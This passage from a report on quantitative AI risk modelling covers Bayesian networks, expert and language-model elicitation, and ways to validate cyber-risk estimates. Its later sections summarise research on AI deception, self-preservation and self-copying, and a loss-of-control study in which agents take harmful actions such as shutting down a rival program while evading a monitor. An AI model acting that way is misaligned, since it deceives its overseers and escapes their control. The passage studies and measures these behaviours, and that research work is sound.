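and the yearly risk is 1.4%. The same test result now puts the developer over its limit. Nobody knows whether 20% is the right figure, but leaving the variable out amounts to assuming that it is zero. The developer could update the 20% with measurements such as Anthropic's, although their weak agreement means that each should count for little.

Tests related to loss of control are even harder to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation, mostly in models from before mid-2025. It assesses whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last question. The only two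 studies of whether a model can copy itself to other computers had opposing results.

Uuk and colleagues call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" and stress that this is not a probability. A modeller therefore can't enter it into a network, and would instead have to estimate how often an experiment produces deception in models that would deceive people in real use and in models that would not. If an artificial set-up produces deception about equally often in both groups, the experiment has a likelihood ratio near 1. Uuk and colleagues add that for the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to run a realistic test responsibly.

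### Evidence from outside the developer

Developers have less opportunity to influence the results of outside tests, which also cover their competitors. In July 2026, British and American government institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven, so this test still separates strong models.

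Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A simulation that doesn't penalise noise could therefore overstate how often an attack would succeed against a company with good monitoring.

Reports from security companies cover a much wider range of attacks. But Jackson and colleagues point out that these companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products, and recommend combining several kinds of sources. Five reports from companies that sell email filters would not correct for this, because their commercial motive would be a shared parent of all five, like the leaked answers.

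Incidents are the most direct evidence that attackers are using a model. Jackson and colleagues describe two that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

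A period without incidents is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on how good the monitoring is. Suppose a developer with good monitoring would discover at least one such campaign in a year with probability 60% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. Discovering one has a likelihood ratio of 6. Discovering none has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.9, about 0.44, so a quiet year is evidence that the risk is low. If poor monitoring cuts the chances of discovery to 12% and 2%, a discovery still has a ratio of 6, but a quiet year has a ratio of 0.88 / 0.98, about 0.9, and hardly changes the estimate.

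To find out which case applies, the developer could plant simulated attacks in its own traffic and count how many the monitors catch. This would not cover criminals who use another company's model. For information about them, the developer would have to rely on victims, the police and security companies.

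## How far the result depends on the experts' probabilities

Test results and incident reports only adjust a probability that somebody chose beforehand. In the example network, the model had a 10% prior probability of having the dangerous ability, and a positive test put the yearly risk at 1.78%, above the tolerance of 1%. A more sceptical expert might have chosen a prior of 2%. After the same test, the probability of the ability would be

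(0.85 × 0.02) / (0.85 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.98) = 10.4%

and the yearly risk would be

0.104 × 3.8% + 0.896 × 0.5% = 0.84%

The developer would then be within its tolerance. With a prior of 30%, the risk would be 2.84%.

We can find the prior at which the finding changes by working backward from the tolerance. If q is the probability of the ability after the test, the risk is exactly 1% when

q × 3.8% + (1 − q) × 0.5% = 1%

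This gives q = 15.2%, or odds of 0.179 to 1. A positive test multiplies the odds by 5.67, so the odds before the test were 0.179 / 5.67 = 0.0315 to 1, which is a prior of about 3.1%. For a negative test, the same calculation gives a prior of about 50%.

| Prior | After a negative test | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.1% | Within the tolerance | Within the tolerance |
| 3.1% to 50% | Within the tolerance | Tolerance exceeded |
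| Above 50% | Tolerance exceeded | Tolerance exceeded |

The test can change the conclusion only in the middle row. In the other two, the prior determines the conclusion whatever the test result. The lower boundary is the bigger problem, because few experts could explain why they chose 2% rather than 4%.

Real estimates can matter just as much. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The questions were about 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

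Suppose the tolerance for this risk were 1% a year, and 0.3% were the risk without the new abilities. The risk would exceed the tolerance once the probability that models had the abilities passed

(1 − 0.3) / (1.5 − 0.3) = 58%

If the median expert had said 0.9% instead of 1.5%, no test result could have led to that finding.

### Four questions, asked twice

SaferAI obtained its estimates with the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. As Murray and colleagues describe it, each expert receives the whole risk model with background information, makes a first set of estimates alone, and writes down the reasons. The organisers then bring the group together to discuss the estimates on which the experts disagree most. Afterwards, each expert makes a second set of estimates, again alone. They don't have to reach a consensus or change their minds.

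For each number, SaferAI asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible values, then for their best guess and their confidence in the range. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

An expert's stated confidence in their limits can matter as much as the limits themselves. Two experts might both give a best guess of 50% and limits of 40% and 60%. If one is 60% confident in those limits, a curve fitted to the answers has a 90% range of roughly 30% to 70%. If the other is 95% confident, the 90% range is only about 42% to 58%.

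The experts' most difficult task is to infer, from the hardest benchmark problem an AI model can solve, what else the model could do for a criminal. SaferAI counts a problem as solved if the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Most of the experts have little practice with probabilities, so they get some forecasting advice and a few calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion.

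SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine took part. The network for small-business ransomware alone needed ten numbers at each of five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, or 200 answers per round. This took eight weeks and $10,000, which would be manageable for a large AI developer. Recruiting experts might be harder, since only about one in five accepted, and a developer with many networks would need them again whenever the benchmarks or the attacks changed.

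### What the nine experts disagreed about

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%. If attackers already gain administrator rights 70% of the time, an expert can multiply that by at most about 1.43, whereas an estimate of ten criminal groups has no such limit.

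SaferAI also checked whether the experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of the stated ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. This correlation is 1 if wider ranges always go with larger distances and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The expert at 0.08 was about as sure of answers far from the group's average as of those close to it.

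That expert may have had good reasons, and the whole group could be wrong. The correlation measures whether experts take disagreement into account, not whether they are right. Still, it suggests that a developer should not give more weight to an expert just because their ranges are narrow.

Some of the experts' answers also had simpler problems. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, perhaps because they had overlooked the original figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. A developer could catch both problems with an automatic check and ask the expert whether the answer was deliberate.

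Outside review may catch other errors. In the test with three falsified probabilities, Murray and colleagues had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, which makes the result less impressive. They had changed these three steps of the ransomware attack:

| Step | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
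| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Gather the data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer noticed the direction of all three errors but understated the size of two. If he had missed all three, the attack's estimated chance of success would have fallen from 6.4% to 3.9%. That still looks plausible, because two of the errors raised the estimate and partly offset the third, which lowered it. A plausible overall estimate is therefore weak evidence that the individual probabilities are right.

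SaferAI also acknowledges that experts who review a finished model may shift their own estimates towards its numbers. It suggests having several experts build their own models and then reconcile the differences, but this would cost more.

### Combining the answers

Even when experts are honest and careful, someone has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose three experts think that 10, 30 and 200 criminal groups, respectively, would use a new AI model for small-business ransomware. With SaferAI's original values for the other factors, the expected loss per group is about $10.4 million a year.

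| Method | Number of groups | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | $835 million |
| Median | 30 | $313 million |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of 10 × 30 × 200) | 39 | $408 million |
| Weights of 50%, 40% and 10% | 37 | $386 million |

If the tolerance were an expected loss of $500 million, the developer would exceed it only under the first method. The developer therefore has to choose a method before it sees the answers, or it could pick whichever gives the result it wants.

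The weights in the last row could come from the experts' performance. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", published in 1991, experts also give ranges for test questions whose answers the organisers know. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim and are narrow enough to be useful. For cyberattacks, the questions might be about ransom payments in a recent quarter. But knowing about those payments doesn't necessarily help an expert predict what criminals would do with an unreleased model. With only a handful of experts and test questions, luck would also affect the weights.

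SaferAI gives all its experts equal weight. Since every simulated draw comes from a single expert, the final range contains all their views instead of a compromise between them. This matters when one expert disagrees strongly with the rest. If eight experts put a developer's yearly risk at 0.4% and a ninth puts it at 8%, the average is 1.24%, which exceeds a 1% tolerance although eight of the nine think the developer is within it. The median is 0.4%, the same as if the ninth expert had agreed with the others.

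The most informative remedy is to run the network separately for each expert and publish all nine results. Readers could then see that the finding depends on the ninth expert and look at that expert's reasons. The expert may have misread a question, or may be the only one who knows about a new kind of attack.

### Replacing the experts with language models

Because human experts were hard to find, SaferAI used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts for its other eight networks. On the ransomware network, where SaferAI had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were all within 15% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. As a result, the increase in risk that the human experts expected from AI could be more than ten times the increase that the simulated experts expected.

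The simulated experts also agreed more with one another, but this is not reassuring, because the same language model played all five roles and drew on mostly the same information for each. The human experts became less certain about more capable AI, but the simulated ones did not do so consistently. A developer that relied on the simulated experts could be most overconfident about its next model, for which it has the least evidence.

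In February 2026, researchers proposed an automated version of the Delphi method, in which simulated experts also read a summary of one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They later reran SaferAI's ransomware questionnaire with two language models, each playing all five experts. This took about 11 minutes per panel and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. The table gives the panels' median answers for the most capable AI.

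| | Criminal groups | Attempts per group per year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

Other things being equal, the expected loss would be almost 19 times as high with one language model as with the other. Both panels gave much the same reasons why the numbers could not rise indefinitely, including police action and the limited capacity of ransomware suppliers, but they set very different limits. An outsider using the written reasons to check the estimates, as intended, could not have told which panel was closer to the truth, or even which had given the higher number.

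An ambiguous worksheet also misled most of the simulated experts. It gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and their average payment ($550,000). The experts were supposed to estimate the average payment among victims who pay, but in each panel four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims. SaferAI's network already multiplies the payment by the chance that the victim pays, so using the lower figure would count the 30% twice and reduce the damage per attack from $815,000 to about $700,000. The human experts had understood the question. After the researchers reworded it, all the simulated experts started close to $550,000.

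The discussion round made this error worse in one panel. The only Claude expert who had read the question correctly cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing the others' much lower figures. Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its answer and pointed out that the others seemed to be answering a different question. The misreading produces a figure 70% too low, which matches the largest gap SaferAI found between its human and simulated experts, so ambiguous wording may explain part of that gap.

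The automated method did much better when there were known answers. The researchers hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from descriptions of the agent and other agents' scores. Across three benchmarks, the estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. On Cybench, the average error was under 5 percentage points for both language models, compared with 13 to 19 points when they had to recall the score without context. So the panels were not just repeating scores they had seen in training.

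These results show that language models can judge how AI agents compare on tests. They give much less evidence that the models can estimate how many criminals would use an agent or how much damage they would cause, the questions on which the panels disagreed most. Agreement with human experts is also limited evidence, because human panels differ from each other. Two panels that SaferAI had earlier asked about the chance of developing malware with AI gave estimates 16.6 percentage points apart on average, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one of them.

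Simulated panels are cheap, so they could still be useful between reviews by human experts. In a test about sea-level rise, adding several years of new measurements to the instructions lowered a simulated panel's median estimates by about 20%. A developer could rerun a panel after each incident and call in human experts if its estimates changed a lot. It could also have several language models answer every question, and large differences between their answers would show which estimates most need human attention.

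### Which estimates deserve more work

A developer can't improve every estimate, so it has to identify the ones that could change the finding. The simplest way is to vary each input over a plausible range while holding the others fixed. The table shows the results for the example network after a positive test, starting from a yearly risk of 1.78%. The ranges are invented.

| Input | Original value | Range | Yearly risk |
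|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the ability | 10% | 2–30% | 0.84–2.84% |
| Chance that the safeguards fail | 10% | 5–30% | 1.43–3.17% |
| Chance of a positive test without the ability | 15% | 5–30% | 2.66–1.29% |
| Chance of an attack if the model has the ability and the safeguards hold | 2% | 1–4% | 1.43–2.47% |
| Chance of an attack without the ability | 0.5% | 0.1–1% | 1.53–2.08% |

Of the inputs, only the prior can bring the estimated risk within the developer's tolerance. More research on the last input would not change whether the developer meets its tolerance, because the estimated risk exceeds it at both ends of that input's range.

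Changing one input at a time can miss combinations that would change the conclusion. If the prior were 5%, the risk would be 1.26%. If the safeguards failed only 2% of the time, it would be 1.22%. Either change alone leaves the risk above the developer's tolerance, but both together reduce it to 0.93%, which is within the tolerance.

*Global* sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. SaferAI used Borgonovo's delta, which measures how much the distribution of the total loss changes when one factor, such as the number of criminal groups, becomes known.

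| Yearly loss | Number of groups unknown | Few groups | Many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| High | 20% | 5% | 35% |

Learning that there are few groups changes the three probabilities by 30, 15 and 15 percentage points. Half the sum of these changes is 30 points, or 0.3. Learning that there are many groups also gives 0.3, so the index, which is the average, is 0.3. An index of 0 would mean that knowing the number of groups didn't help predict the loss.

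SaferAI used this index to find that its four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. But the index covers the whole distribution of losses, and a developer may care only about whether the risk is within its tolerance. A factor that moves the loss from very low to fairly low can have a large index without affecting whether the risk is within tolerance.

*Value of information* is more directly useful here, because it compares the cost of new evidence with the benefit of a better decision. After the first positive test, the developer in the example could run a second, independent one. The chance of a negative result is

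0.386 × 0.15 + 0.614 × 0.85 = 58%

A negative result would return the risk to 0.83%, within the tolerance. If holding the model back would cost $20 million, the second test has an expected benefit of 0.58 × $20 million, or $11.6 million, so it would be worth running even if it cost several million dollars.

None of these methods can show how much a variable matters if it is not in the network. Murray and colleagues, for example, leave out the chance that tests understate a model's abilities. They expect that this probability would outweigh all the others if it were included, because it would affect every network at once.

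### Ranges of probability

An expert who can't choose between 2% and 10% could give the whole range. A *credal network* is a Bayesian network that accepts such ranges and returns the lowest and highest risk consistent with them. In the example, a prior of 2–10% leads to a yearly risk of 0.84–1.78% after a positive test. The tolerance lies inside this range, so the experts don't know enough to say whether the developer is exceeding it.

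Using a range shows the experts' disagreement, which an average would hide, but the intervals quickly become wide. If the chance that the safeguards fail is also uncertain, at 5–30%, the yearly risk could be from 0.75% to 3.17%. With ten or twenty uncertain inputs, almost every interval would include the tolerance. The ends of the interval also require every input to take its most favourable or least favourable value at once, which is unlikely unless the inputs share a cause. Murray and colleagues decided against credal networks partly because these networks can require a lot of computation.

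Reporting the prior at which the finding changes takes less work. The experts in the example would only have to say whether the prior was above or below 3.1%, without agreeing on a number. An expert who thinks it is between 10% and 30% can answer that easily.

### When new data outweigh the prior

Independent test results can make people with very different priors agree. The table gives the yearly risk in the example after a series of positive tests.

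| Independent positive tests | Prior of 2% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57% | 0.83% | 1.49% |
| One | 0.84% | 1.78% | 2.84% |
| Two | 1.81% | 3.08% | 3.58% |
| Three | 3.10% | 3.64% | 3.76% |

After two positive tests, all three experts would agree that the developer exceeds its tolerance, and after a third, their estimates of the risk would be nearly the same.

This stops working if the tests share a flaw. In the earlier example with a 10% chance that the answers had leaked, two positive tests multiply the odds of the ability by about 7 instead of 32. A third lowers the factor to about 6 because it makes a leak more likely. For the expert with a prior of 2%, the factor would have to reach 8.75 before the risk exceeded the tolerance. No number of positive results from such tests would be enough, so the developer would have to find another kind of evidence.

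Data can also correct estimates of common events. In the earlier phishing example, 15 of 30 real emails got through, which moved an expert's estimate from 20% to 42.5%. A second expert's estimate of 60%, given the same weight, would move to 52.5%. If 150 of 300 emails got through, the two estimates would be 49% and 50.3%, and the original disagreement would no longer matter.

Even after three positive tests, the chance of a billion-dollar attack still depends on the experts' 2% and 20% in the table of attack probabilities, because the tests measure only the model's ability. If the 2% should have been 4%, the yearly risk for a model that certainly has the ability would be 5.6% instead of 3.8%. Nobody could discover such an error by watching for attacks, because developers replace their models long before enough years have passed. The best available data would be on the smaller steps that lead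 to such an attack, and experts would still have to judge how often those steps end in a catastrophe.

No evidence can correct a prior of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. An expert who considers an ability impossible should therefore enter a very small number instead. Seven independent positive tests would raise a prior of one in a million to about 16%, just enough to put the developer over its tolerance.

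## How the monitoring could be validated

A probability can be wrong even when experts agree on it and data support it. The most direct check would be to compare the number of catastrophes that occur with the network's estimate, but this would take centuries.

If the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a quiet record, at 95% confidence, solves

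(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the answer is close to 3/n.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Confirming that the risk of a catastrophe is within a tolerance of 1% a year would take about 300 years without one. If one catastrophe occurred during that period, it would take about 470 years.

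Twelve developers would together accumulate 300 years of experience in 25 calendar years, but those years are not independent, because the developers face the same attackers and copy one another's safeguards.

A catastrophe could discredit a network much faster. If one network had put the yearly risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, a catastrophe in the first year would favour the second by 50 to 1. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues describe the dilemma that validating a risk model requires the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. The workshop participants did not resolve this, but they suggested testing parts of a model.

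### Five tests of validity

Psychologists have long had to validate measurements of things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. In 2013, Pitchforth and Mengersen adapted psychologists' methods to Bayesian networks and described seven tests. Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley think it isn't enough to check a network against the available data or ask experts whether they broadly agree with it, so they suggest how five of the tests could work for AI.

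*Nomological validity* means that the network's structure fits what specialists already know about attacks. To test it, researchers who did not build the network could take 50 well-documented attacks and try to trace each one along the network's arrows. Some attacks by the criminal group Cl0p would fit SaferAI's ransomware network poorly. Cl0p was once known for both stealing and encrypting its victims' data, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that it now increasingly steals data without encrypting it. The network would count such an attack as failed.

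*Face validity* means that specialists think the network measures what it is supposed to measure. This is a weak test if they see only a plausible total risk. The test is harder to pass if they first predict which way the risk should move after each of ten changes, such as companies adding offline backups, and then compare their predictions with the network's results. One of SaferAI's results would fail this test, because the total risk based on the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell when the AI model could solve harder tasks.

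*Content validity* concerns how much of the risk the network covers. Someone who has not seen the network could draw a random sample of serious incidents and work out how much of the damage came from kinds of attack that the network includes. SaferAI's small-business ransomware network implies about $21 million in ransom payments a year without AI. The analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million worldwide in 2024, so the network covers less than 3% of the total. This is acceptable for a model of one narrow kind of attack, but a developer would need many such models to assess its total risk.

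*Concurrent validity* means that the results agree with other measurements made at about the same time. SaferAI did a rough check of this. The ten ransomware groups in its estimate have about 100 members in total, out of the roughly 3,000 people it thinks carry out attacks with rented ransomware. If all 3,000 earned as much as those 100, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the comparison figure of $813 million. But errors in the number of groups and the size of a ransom could cancel out, and the comparison covers only the scenario without AI. To check the estimated effect of AI, Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a network's results with those of red-teaming. A developer could rank ten models by the network's estimate of an attacker's chance of success, then see whether red-teamers who didn't help build the network produce the same ranking.

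*Predictive validity* is the most demanding test. Jackson and colleagues ask whether a network given only the earlier data would have predicted new incidents, such as the two AI-assisted campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. A single campaign can't settle this, because a network that gave it a 20% chance may have been right. One in five events with that probability should happen.

### Scoring forecasts

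With many forecasts, researchers can measure accuracy using the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Two imaginary networks might make these forecasts for the next quarter:

| Event | Network A | Network B | Did it happen? |
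|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the model | 80% | 95% | Yes |
| Criminals advertise access to the model on a known forum | 70% | 90% | Yes |
| The monitors miss more than a tenth of planted attacks | 40% | 10% | Yes |
| One ransomware group names more than 100 victims | 20% | 5% | No |

The scores are

A: (0.2² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.13

B: (0.05² + 0.1² + 0.9² + 0.05²) / 4 = 0.21

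Network B's forecasts were closer on three of the four events, but its score is worse because it gave a high probability to the wrong outcome for the monitors. Four forecasts are far too few to choose between the networks, so a developer would want dozens each quarter. The developer should also check calibration, meaning whether events forecast at 20% happen about a fifth of the time.

The Brier score is almost useless for rare events. If the true chance is 1%, a network that estimates 1% will score 0.0099 on average, and one that estimates 3% will score 0.0103. No realistic number of forecasts would reveal that difference in scores, although the first estimate puts the developer within a 1% tolerance and the second puts it outside.

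The forecasts should therefore cover the variables in the middle of the network, such as how often jailbreaks work or how quickly companies repair known flaws. Some should also cover combinations of variables, because a network could be right about how often intruders get in and how often they encrypt a system, but wrong about how often both happen in the same attack.

Experiments can test other variables. The workshop participants suggested comparing a risk model with randomised trials in which some novice hackers get an AI model and others don't. For example, a network might predict that 30% of novices with AI will complete a certain task. If only 6 of 50 succeed, the prediction is probably wrong, since a true rate of 30% would produce six or fewer successes in only about one in 400 such trials. The developer has to make this comparison before it enters the trial results in the network,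 because afterwards the prediction would be partly based on those results.

When a forecast fails, the modeller has to find out why. Participants recommended listing the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them and the modeller's confidence in them. They also recommended reviewing the list on fixed dates as well as after major changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or a new kind of attack.

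### Planted errors and rival teams

Researchers can also test the people who check a network by planting errors for them to find. SaferAI's reviewer objected to all three planted errors, but a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Catching 30 out of 30 would show, with 95% confidence, that the reviewer finds at least 90% of errors like these.

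A larger test could include mistakes in the diagram, such as a missing arrow. The organisers would also have to count false alarms, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every planted error.

Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real errors. The network would then have had about 15 real errors, of which about 3 remain. This estimate of remaining errors is too low if the real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

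Another test is to have two teams each independently build a network for the same tolerance from the same evidence. If their results differ, they can exchange numbers to find the cause. The percentages below are invented yearly risks.

| | Team A's numbers | Team B's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Team A's diagram | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Team B's diagram | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Most of the disagreement here comes from the diagrams, so collecting more expert estimates would do little to resolve it. The exchange works only if the two diagrams share enough variables. The workshop participants warned that results from different kinds of model can be hard to compare.

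Agreement between the teams would be encouraging but could come from shared mistakes, just as SaferAI's simulated experts could agree with the human experts without either group being right. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, but AI risk models do not yet have a track record that would allow this.

Participants also proposed checks that need no outside data, such as testing whether the most important variables stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. A network that passes is less sensitive to the choice of experts, but it could still be consistently wrong.

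### Backtesting and near misses

In a *backtest*, researchers give the network only the evidence available at an earlier date and compare its predictions with what happened next. For example, they could build a ransomware network from data up to the end of 2023 and have it predict attacks in 2024 and 2025. They should also score a simple forecast, such as last year's number plus the usual growth. If the network can't beat that forecast, its extra detail hasn't improved its predictions.

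Human experts can't forget what they have learned since 2023, so their estimates may be better than they would have been at the time. A language model whose training data end before the test period would avoid this problem, but it would be old and probably a poorer forecaster.

The records are also often unreliable. SaferAI found recent figures for the average ransom payment ranging from about $550,000 (from the ransomware response company Coveware) to $2.73 million (from the security company CrowdStrike). A prediction of $1.2 million would be about twice Coveware's figure and less than half of CrowdStrike's. Costs also change quickly for reasons that may have nothing to do with AI. In a survey by the security company Sophos, businesses with less than $10 million in revenue reported recovery costs of $1.2 million in 2024, up from $160,000 the year before.

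Near misses are more common than catastrophes and provide more evidence about how serious harm begins. If a network implies that a developer's agents will nearly cause a serious incident twice a year, and the developer records six such events in one year, the network probably understates this part of the risk, because it implied only a 1.7% chance of six or more. But better monitoring can also raise the count, so the developer has to record how closely it monitored the agents.

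AI has nothing like the nuclear industry's scored record of near-accidents, and the workshop participants considered AI near misses poorly documented. They pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model, which gave airlines a third party to report to when they were reluctant to share data directly with their regulators.

### A test with attacks from 2026

SaferAI said in 2026 that it had not compared its nine networks with real incidents but planned to. The workshop paper from September 2026, which several SaferAI researchers co-wrote, says the field still lacks such validation.

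The small-business ransomware network is the best candidate because SaferAI has published the most detail about it. The table combines the simulated experts' most likely values for the two levels of AI with SaferAI's original values for a world without AI. Each group is assumed to still make 200 attempts a year.

| | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
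| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 263 | 499 |

Multiplying the most likely values is cruder than SaferAI's simulation, but it gives a checkable prediction that successful attacks should roughly double with the AI of late 2025 and almost quadruple with the stronger AI. The best models of 2026 belong somewhere between the last two columns, since they solve all of Cybench but lack up-to-date BountyBench scores. SaferAI says its results are not forecasts of real risk, so the test would examine a conditional claim about what happens if attackers can use AI of a given ability.

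The absolute number of attacks would be a poor test because the experts' ranges are so wide. For the number of groups alone, the 90% range is 4 to 58 with the AI of late 2025 and 5 to 64 with the stronger AI, so almost any plausible count would fit both.

Comparing two kinds of victim is more promising. In SaferAI's networks, AI greatly increases the number of successful ransomware attacks on small businesses but has a modest effect on attacks on large companies. Researchers could collect cases from insurers and incident-response firms for 2023 and 2026, sort them by the victim's size, and compare the growth in each group. Before looking at the data, they would have to publish their definitions and the result that would count against the networks.

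In an invented example, cases rise from 400 to 720 among small businesses and from 200 to 260 among large companies. The growth factors are 1.8 and 1.3, so the growth factor for attacks on small businesses is 1.8 / 1.3 = 1.38 times as large. If a new law made all victims 20% more likely to report, both factors would be too high, but their ratio would still be right. The ratio would be misleading if the law applied only to large companies.

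Official figures from 2026 show a rise in attacks but are too coarse for this comparison. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, which fits SaferAI's decision to start from existing attacks and adjust the numbers. However, cheaper and more persistent attacks suggest more attempts, which fits less well with the finding that the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of the extra risk.

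Japan's figures are more precise. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) counts 830 breaches by unauthorised access reported to the privacy regulator in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from less than 7 to about 52.

That is a much larger increase than the network implies, but it doesn't refute the network. The Japanese figure covers victims of every size, attackers of every kind, and breaches without ransomware. It compares October with the spring, when criminals could already use AI, whereas SaferAI's starting point is a world without AI. Companies also report a breach when they discover it, which may be long after it happened. A flaw in one widely used product could have led to hundreds of reports within days, so the 16 days may not be representative.

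It is also unclear how many of the attacks involved AI. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to have involved it, but the workshop participants pointed out that public databases of software flaws typically don't record AI's role in an attack. Investigators could examine a random sample of 200 cases for traces of AI, such as prompts left on a server. They would miss attackers who deleted those traces. They would also count some criminals who used AI but would have carried out the same attack without it. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will be harder to find recent attacks that didn't involve AI for comparison.

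Better defences could hide the effect of AI. If AI doubled attackers' chance of success and improved security halved it, the number of successful attacks would stay the same. SaferAI's network would then appear wrong by a factor of two even if its estimate of AI's help was right. The researchers therefore need data on defences too, such as how quickly small businesses repair known flaws. The British agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so the differences between companies could be large.

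The best models had solved all of Cybench by the spring, but the British rise began in September, when attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to better ones. SaferAI's networks assume that attackers have full access to a model of the chosen ability, so a fair test would use the scores of the models that criminals actually had, which may be well below the best scores.

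### A score for loss of control

For loss of control, researchers don't even have statistics on ordinary cases to compare with a model's predictions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used simulations instead in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They address the same question of whether tests that are easy to run can predict more serious failures, though their method is not a Bayesian network.

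Thirteen models were tested on 29 tasks covering three factors: goals that conflict with what people want, the ability to cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. The loss-of-control score is the product of the three factor scores, so it is high only if all three are fairly high. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

The researchers then tested the models in 400 longer simulated cases, 20 for each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent is short of memory on a shared computer and can free some by shutting down a rival program. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, missed it when reading the record afterwards.

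For each scenario, the score used only the three properties that the scenario involved, such as power-seeking, autonomy and deception. Across all pairs of models and scenarios, the score had a correlation of 0.57 with the failure rate, which means it accounts for about a third of the variation (0.57² = 0.32). When Huang and colleagues averaged each model's results over all the scenarios, the correlation rose to 0.84. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.54 to 0.95.

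This is evidence that short tests can help identify which models will fail more often in longer simulations. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-27B against the undesirable goals on which it had scored worst, and its average failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect reduced the rate further, to 22%. Training against all five undesirable goals also lowered the rate to 25%, so targeting the worst ones did not reduce failures more, but it did preserve more of the model's general ability.

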